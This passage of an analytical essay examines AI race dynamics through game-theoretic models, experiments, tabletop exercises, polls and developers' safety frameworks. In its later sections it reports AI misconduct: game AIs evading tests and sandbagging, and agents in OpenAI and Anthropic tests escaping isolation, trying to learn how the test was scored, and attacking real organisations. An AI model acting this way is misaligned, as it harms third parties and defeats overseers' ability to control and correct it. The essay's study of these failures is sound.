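| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when none of them knows where it stands, because giving up safety would bring only a small and uncertain improvement in a team's chance of winning. When every team knows where all the others stand, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has very little room for precautions.

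When enmity and µ are both low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength, as the last row of the table shows. The paper's abstract is therefore too simple when it says that the danger increases the more teams know, and the paper later qualifies that claim.

More teams usually mean more danger, except, again, when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the chance of disaster is about 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is more useful than splitting them up.

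In 2013 they thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today's developers publish benchmark scores and sell products that their rivals can test, so they know much more about each other. But a company can't tell from a benchmark score how far it is from superintelligence, so the present race probably lies somewhere between the columns.

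This doesn't make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can undermine the trust rivals need to reach agreements. False information can also be worse than none. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper, warns that a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, creating more risk than if it had known the truth. If American officials are wrong to believe that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, better intelligence about China might make them more careful.

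### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In Armstrong's model, teams always build the AI and decide only how carefully to do it. Other models start with the choice of whether to race. Suppose each of two countries values the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 5 | 2 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to race don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

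These payoffs don't include the chance that people lose control of the resulting AI. If that chance is r, and losing control is worth 0 to everyone, then every payoff except the one for mutual restraint must be multiplied by 1 − r. Racing alone is now worth 5 × (1 − r), which is less than the 4 for mutual restraint once r is above 0.2. A country that trusts its rival to show restraint then does better by showing restraint too.

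A country that expects its rival to race should still race, since 2 × (1 − r) is more than 1 × (1 − r). Game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and the countries could end up in either, depending on what each expects of the other.

How much trust does restraint need? Take r = 0.4, and let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining is worth 4q + 0.6(1 − q), and racing is worth 3q + 1.2(1 − q). The two are equal when q = 0.6(1 − q), which makes q 0.375. So restraint is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is at least 37.5 percent likely to restrain. The figure drops quickly as the risk rises:

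| Chance of losing control (r) | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.2 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 17% |

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, and that the assumptions that make winning so valuable also make racing very risky. Advocates of racing assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up. But fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and few things would be worse to lose control of than a system that can defeat any army.

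In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country gets 10 if both countries show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only it shows restraint. (Their table fits their text only if each cell lists the second player's payoff first.) A country with these payoffs should show restraint if it thinks its rival has at least a one in nine chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification, the means of checking that others keep an agreement, could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

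The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, but less well against someone who expects gradual progress and so sees less to gain from winning and perhaps less danger. Katzke and Futerman also count damage to democracy among the harms of winning, since the few people who directed a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country too. This is a failure of command that should worry citizens, though a leader who expected to be one of those few people might not see it as a harm.

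In these models, a rational state may also go ahead despite a serious risk. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then build. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, it would hold back, even though the technology was no safer.

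The RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for both kinds of dilemma. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards AGI. The first to reach it receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because of the added danger.

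A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for example, the gain is 1.6, so any c above 1.6 makes mutual restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues say the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries think the prize outweighs the danger, but despite their title, they don't claim that it must be one.

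Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in each round whether to accelerate, and earn money from ordinary AI, until one of them builds AGI. Each country can then threaten to accelerate for good if the other accelerates once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat is enough to sustain restraint, provided that the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both race. When AGI is likely to arrive soon, the threat is weaker because there may be no later round to carry it out in. The model keeps the chance of arrival constant, but comparing the two cases suggests that agreements get harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these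 too could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule for when one dilemma turns into the other. The rule compares how bad disaster is with how good winning is, both measured relative to mutual restraint. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. In the illustrative payoffs above, winning alone is worth 1 more than mutual restraint and disaster is worth 4 less, so the threshold is 20 percent.

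This threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, although people usually give that as the reason for racing. But a worse loss does raise the amount of trust a country needs before choosing restraint. If restraining alone were worth 0 instead of 1, racing alone would still stop being worthwhile above r = 0.2, but at r = 0.4 a country would need to be about 55 percent confident that its rival would also restrain itself, up from 37.5 percent.

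One commenter on the essay doubted that leaders would weigh things this way. The commenter wrote that getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed that might accept a risk that would be absurd for the country.

The worked example also assumes that both countries see the same risk. If one puts r at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, racing alone is worth 4.5 to the second country, so it races whatever its rival does. The first country, if it understands this, has to race as well, so the less worried country in effect decides for both. Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests that the Pentagon might be the less worried side.

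### Spending a lead on safety

Some people accept that the risk is serious and conclude that America should try harder to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a country could "cash in" part of its lead for extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength and oversee it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the passage and reject the plan.

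Armstrong's formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a larger lead allows more safety. With enmity at 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the safety it allows from 0.25 to 0.5. But the teams in that model get their leads by luck and decide on their precautions afterwards. A real developer gets ahead partly by moving fast, which may mean skipping the safety work it plans to catch up on later.

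The leader in the model also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and gains nothing by finishing early, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A company with impatient investors will want to use some of its lead for products, and so may a government that counts market share as victory. Both may fail to recognise when they ought to stop.

Rendall and colleagues use "triple risk" in their paper's title to mean that the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI no matter who built it. They regard the first two risks as familiar from earlier arms races.

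A race could lead to war in several ways. It might push armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so it would be hard to judge who was ahead, and both sides might think they would win a war. A country that saw its rival about to gain a permanent advantage might attack while it still could.

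Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear-armed country is frightening. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States might fight anyway.

As for losing control, they argue that a race would leave less time for alignment research, draw people and money away from it, and make secrecy more common and cooperation harder. The least cautious developer might then determine the outcome for everyone.

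These risks add up. Suppose a race carries a 10 percent chance of losing control and a separate 12 percent chance of a war that would be just as bad. Under the payoffs used earlier, neither risk by itself makes it a bad choice to race while the rival holds back, since each is below the threshold of 20 percent. But the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.88, or about 79 percent, which puts the combined risk just above the threshold. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore do the same.

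Rendall and colleagues also object to particular steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. They write that he seems to assume China would not go to war to stop the United States from getting superintelligence first. The United States would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow it with bearable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

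Katzke and Futerman raise a related difficulty, which is that the lead disappears if spies can steal the work, but the rival has more reason to attack if they can't. They consider ways out, such as keeping the whole project secret, but think a project of that size would be too conspicuous to hide. They treat too briefly a middle case in which spying is slow enough to leave a lead of some months, and the rival is too unsure of what is happening to risk a war. Threats of sabotage short of war are also possible, and they raise their own problems between rivals.

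Finally, Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would give up some of its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration "has shown little concern" about whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is slightly overstated, since the AI Action Plan includes control research. But the plan has no trigger for slowing a project down, and a government that intends to use its lead for safety will need one.

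None of this shows that a small lead would be better than a large one. In Armstrong's model with public information, close races are the most dangerous. If the United States and China will race even if advised not to, Aschenbrenner may be right to want a large gap between them.

### When a lead, or better safety, makes things worse

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states that lasts for many rounds. Both states learn more about a dangerous technology over time, but their progress depends partly on chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

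If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't cut corners and a clear lead keeps the risk down. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will cut corners because it has no other way to win. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is some way behind and can win only by leaving the track. The laggard may also push the leader into taking more risks. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

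This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, since the case he has in mind looks much like the dangerous one. He fears China because he thinks it is capable and its victory would be terrible. If China's leaders feel the same about America, a modest American lead might make them reckless. Armstrong's model leaves this out because the leader always gives up just enough safety to make a gamble pointless, so the follower never gambles.

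The other surprising result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. Making a version of the technology safer directly reduces the risk from using it, but also makes people more willing to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation, and it is sometimes larger than the first.

For example, with the earlier payoffs and r = 0.25, racing alone is worth 3.75, so two countries that trust each other show restraint, and there is no risk. Suppose researchers then find a better method of control, which reduces r to 0.15. Racing alone is now worth 4.25, so both countries race, and the risk rises from zero to 15 percent. Each country's payoff falls from 4 to 1.7. Once both are racing, any further improvement in safety does reduce the danger.

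Safety advances are most likely to backfire when someone is holding back because of the danger. They help more reliably when competitors are already using the riskiest version they have, since those competitors can't respond by becoming much more reckless. Stafford and colleagues find that, for the same reason, safety advances are more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies than between mild ones. Bitter enemies are still in more danger overall, because in this model enmity never makes anyone safer.

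Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions to the alignment problem, even without a treaty. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The case for sharing is strong if several developers would go ahead regardless, as seems likely today. It would be weaker if some had stopped out of fear, because a solution could persuade them to start again. A partial solution would be the most worrying to share, because it could have the same effect while leaving much of the danger in place.

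A leader might also use its lead to strike a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides prefer it to a race. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for certain gaps between leader and laggard.

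### Which assumptions matter, and which anyone can check

All of these models can produce either a safe race or a disastrous one, depending on the numbers put into them. Some of those numbers are much easier to find than others.

| Result | What it depends on most | What anyone can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A larger lead allows more safety | The lead, enmity, and how much time precautions take | The lead and the cost of precautions, roughly; enmity only through what rivals say and do |
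| More teams add danger | Whether each team could win, and what it knows about the others | The number of serious developers, though not who is close to a breakthrough |
| Racing alone stops paying above some level of risk | The chance of disaster, and how much better winning alone is than restraining together | Neither in advance; leaders' beliefs about both, in part |
| A longer wait for AGI helps cooperation | The chance of arrival in each period, and earnings in the meantime | Earnings; the chance of arrival only by forecasting |
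| A capable laggard gambles | Its hostility and how far behind it is | The gap, roughly |
| Better safety can increase risk | Whether danger is what holds someone back | Developers' stated reasons for delay, if they are honest |

Even the number of teams is hard to determine. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI, but few of them could have afforded to train one of today's leading models. In Armstrong's model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's choice. The many weak projects would then add little danger, unless a discovery makes powerful AI cheap to build.

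The time that precautions take deserves more attention than it gets. Researchers can estimate leads in months from the dates on which rival models reach the same level, but as the thirty-month example showed, a six-month lead may be plenty or hardly anything, depending on how long precautions take. Developers know how long their security work and testing take and how often this work has delayed a project. If they published those figures, outsiders could judge how much safety work a given lead leaves time for. However, the figures would cover only today's precautions, and nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, or whether any amount of time would be enough.

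The chance of losing control is the most important number in the trust dilemma and the hardest to measure, since there is no superintelligence to test. But leaders' beliefs about that chance matter more than its true value for predicting what governments will do. With the illustrative payoffs, a president who puts the risk at 10 percent will race even if it is really 40 percent. Researchers can learn something about these beliefs by asking people or by watching what officials choose in a simulated crisis.

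## What simulated races and opinion surveys show

The models assume that each player works out and makes its best choice. People often don't, so researchers have put them into simulated races to see what they do.

### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people whom they recruited online and paid to play in pairs. Each pair played two companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

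Choosing Unsafe put the winner at risk of a setback, which meant losing all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Their payoff formulas make it possible to compare this game with the trust dilemma. The table gives average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe earns about 5 units, whatever the maximum risk.

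| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed to choose Safe | Unsafe choices observed after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | Safe never pays | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

At 60 and 90 percent risk, the game is a trust dilemma, and players should have been far more careful at 90 percent. At that level, Safe is the better choice if there is even a 3 percent chance that the rival will choose it too. Yet people chose Unsafe just as often as they did at 60 percent. The calculation is a simplification, because real players could switch between rounds and may have cared about more than their average earnings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that competitors will slow down when they learn that the danger is greater.

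Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful and that a person's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose Unsafe more often at 10 percent risk, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60-percent-risk group. The difference in Unsafe choices isn't statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and the pairing of players.

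The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were more than twice as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data after their predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this difference was significant in only one of the two full versions of the regression. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that a capable competitor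 who is behind will take risks.

The game better supports the idea that restraint depends on what each side sees the other do. But the players saw their rival's choice after every round, and governments can't observe each other's safety work this way.

The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models one developer's failure is a disaster for everybody. An experiment in which one player's recklessness could ruin both would test the models more directly, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. Sharing the risk might even make people less careful, since a player who always chose Safe could still lose everything because of the other player.

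### Games with governments and companies

Tabletop exercises are much richer than this but much harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies trying to build radically transformative AI. There are usually four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and acquired fixed rules a year later. By 2024 its organisers had run 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours.

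The games ended in very different futures, but some behaviour recurred. The game's developers found that the companies generally ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Axios reports that the developers had grown more worried about this.

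This is the preventive war that Rendall and colleagues consider possible but are cautious about predicting. The games show that people in that situation find it a natural move. They don't show how likely it is, because a player who orders an attack on a nuclear-armed country faces no real retaliation. The lessons also come from the game's three lead facilitators, who knew what they were looking for.

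The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a race to superintelligence. In the group's games, people play governments, AI companies and AI systems. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals from a set that includes harmless and dangerous ones.

One player has described two games that started from opposite assumptions. In the first, the American president was unusually competent and worried about losing control of AI, and led an international agreement to pause it. The pause held and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried one, the American companies behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

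China did badly in the second game because it had less computing power and fewer allies, and so had little to offer an American side that didn't share its fears. As in the trust dilemma, the less worried country in effect decided for both. It also mattered which country was worried, something that examples with identical payoffs for both countries can't show.

Even so, these were two games with different briefings. The second started about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to bargain. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The AI systems in the games were also extremely persuasive, and the player who described the games wasn't sure that real ones would be.

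Some of the most useful moments concerned control inside a single company. The American companies tested their AI but failed to detect that it wanted power, because their tests mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. When a power struggle broke out at one laboratory, it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. A bigger lead over China would not have prevented either of these failures, the first of behavioural control and the second of command. In another tabletop game, a well-meaning AI deliberately underperformed to make the transition to advanced AI less abrupt. It kept announcing that it was doing so, and its alarmed operators concluded that it was hostile.

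### What RAND's players recommended

The research organisation RAND runs crisis exercises that nobody wins or loses. Players act as senior American officials at a meeting of the National Security Council, and each session ends with advice to the president. Girven, a member of the team, writes that it ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, each using one of nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they played for more than 1,400 hours, which works out at about 13 people per session.

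In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario opens with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

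Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some options they identified would give companies access to classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

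Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Doing so would have weakened command, because some of the procedures that slow a government down also let people object.

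Two Moonshots is good evidence about which beliefs lead people to which policies. For example, it suggests that an official's view of the first-mover advantage may matter as much as any new fact about China. It can't show whether the United States would race without a Chinese crash programme, because the scenario starts with the announcement of one. Nobody plays China either, so an American team that offers Beijing an agreement never finds out whether Beijing would accept or cheat.

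Players also struggled to judge whether the claims about AGI were true. In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, players had trouble deciding whom to blame. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times and found that players recommended incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If a government mistook an escaped AI for a Chinese attack, it might retaliate against the country whose help it needed.

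Simulated races would be a little more informative with more realistic players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. These exercises simulated AI-enabled crises rather than a race. Even experienced officials know that the stakes aren't real, and they may behave more responsibly in front of colleagues than they would in private.

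Repeating the games under controlled conditions would help more, because when two runs end differently now, nobody can be sure whether the scenario, the players or chance was the cause. RAND could randomly assign groups to two versions of Two Moonshots, one with the Chinese programme and one without, and compare their advice. With 52 sessions in a year, it has the capacity, but it would need enough groups to average out the influence of any one forceful player.

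### Speed or safeguards?

Opinion polls reach many more people, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll of Americans in May 2026, 71 percent thought AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The question didn't mention a rival. Respondents could also give this answer without accepting any tradeoff, because they weren't asked what they would give up to slow AI down.

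Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which voters had to choose between stricter AI rules and less risk to America's lead. A majority chose the stricter rules. Many of them may have found the choice easy because they expected little good from AI. The same firm surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February and found that 70 percent expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43 percent expected a change for the worse and 25 percent for the better.

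Answers can change when a question mentions China in a different way. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked which was the greater risk to American safety, the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI or rapid AI development in the United States. More people chose the first. The group concluded that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions, though it acknowledged that only a minority wanted rapid development.

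These two results are compatible, since someone may think that Chinese leadership is the greater danger and still want strict rules at home. But a politician could quote the first poll as support for regulation and the second as support for racing. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone.

Survey results also depend on the range of options offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute campaigns on AI safety and drew its sample from people who sign up for online surveys, but it presented most options alongside the strongest objection to them and tried several framings. An earlier poll reported by TIME found that a large majority, in both parties, was sceptical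 of racing China without regulation at home. Few people like the idea of no rules at all, so that result is weaker evidence of how strict they want the rules to be.

"Safeguards" could also mean anything from protecting personal data to stopping a training run, so a voter who favours them hasn't necessarily thought about who should command a superintelligence.

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June which country was more advanced in developing AI. Twelve percent chose the United States, 36 percent chose China, 18 percent thought they were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Polls that force people to choose can hide this much uncertainty. A government that wanted to speed up would not have to persuade the 36 percent who already think China is ahead. In the same survey, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI,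 and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. Many Americans therefore seem to want both the lead and the safeguards, and forced-choice polls show which one they say they would give up.

None of these polls included people in China. In a separate 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But people can like AI products without wanting their government to race towards superintelligence, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise something the government promotes.

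Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more work on reducing the risks. The most important number in the trust dilemma is the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was worded. They answered before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably.

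The evidence on security specialists' views comes from essays rather than surveys. RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts in AI, international relations and national security, and its editors think the race between the United States and China is likely to intensify. The editors commissioned the papers, so they can't be treated as a representative sample of the profession. Experts who expect a race may not want one, although officials who hear the forecast often enough may treat it as a reason to hurry.

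## What developers have done under competitive pressure

AI companies face the same choice as the players in these games, but with real systems and real money. In 2026 the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped some work because of safety problems and went on releasing new models. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, but it is still better evidence than any game of how much safety they give up to keep pace.

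### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add in response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the simplest commitment, which was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The required safeguards did not depend on what other companies did, but Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

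Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards and the others didn't, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

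GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports a second reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Later events give this some support, since Anthropic declared in November, less than nine months after dropping the pledge, that its threshold for AI research had been met. But it had rewritten that threshold in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model doesn't cross it if AI greatly speeds up research while other causes slow progress by as much. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which is reasonable, but the company still both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

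What remains of Anthropic's promise to pause is in an appendix. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will match their standard, delaying development if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close rival with poor safeguards, the usual situation in a race. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

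"Highly capable" refers to the threshold that Anthropic declared met in November, so these commitments may already apply, but they probably don't bind Anthropic. OpenAI's best model is about as capable as Anthropic's on one widely used index, so Anthropic can hardly claim that nobody else is close. After the summer's incidents, it also could not easily show that all its rivals have contained the risk. The delay Anthropic announced at the end of November was therefore most likely management's choice, not a requirement of the policy.

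The second commitment resembles restraint in a trust dilemma, where a player holds back if it expects the other to hold back. In the worked example, a country needed to be only 37.5 percent confident that its rival would hold back. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all of its rivals, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The commitment would be much more useful if companies could see each other's safety work.

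Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's, which would be a low standard if the rival had almost none. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions, although a public announcement would at least let others object. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the framework singled out the clause allowing adjustments.

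OpenAI later said, in a document published for regulators, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. An August 2026 Axios report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, suggests that the framework's wording may change.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. The company said that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have tied their safeguards to the conduct of others, although Anthropic offers to do more if its rivals are careful, while OpenAI reserves the right to do less if they are not.

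Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading company who predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only for a time, and that competitive pressures would take over as AI approached human level. This history fits that prediction. The article also notes that Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks after release. So competition has clearly weakened the companies' promises. Their conduct in 2026 was more mixed, partly because their own systems frightened them.

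### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which it believed it had isolated from one another and from the outside world. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

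In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He was alarmed that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

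The time OpenAI took to trace the attack is also worrying. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A developer can't correct a system if it doesn't know what the system is doing. OpenAI then contained the agents, so this was a failure of behavioural control but not a loss of control.

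Anthropic had failures too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests. Amodei calls such incidents less severe than OpenAI's, though as Anthropic's chief executive he is not a neutral judge. He urges every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto asks whether these incidents show uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, and decides that his argument doesn't depend on the answer. The remedy does, because a company can fix a badly isolated test in days but may not know how to train a model that stays inside the test environment even when it could get out. The developers in these cases seem to have had both problems.

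The incidents support the critics' claim that winning the competition does not bring control, because the leading companies could not keep their systems inside their own tests. They are weaker evidence that competition caused the failures. Haste would explain a badly configured test, but so would inexperience with a new kind of system.

### What stopped, and what didn't

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of data. Later they train it with reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The companies used "pause" to mean interrupting either stage or holding back a finished model.

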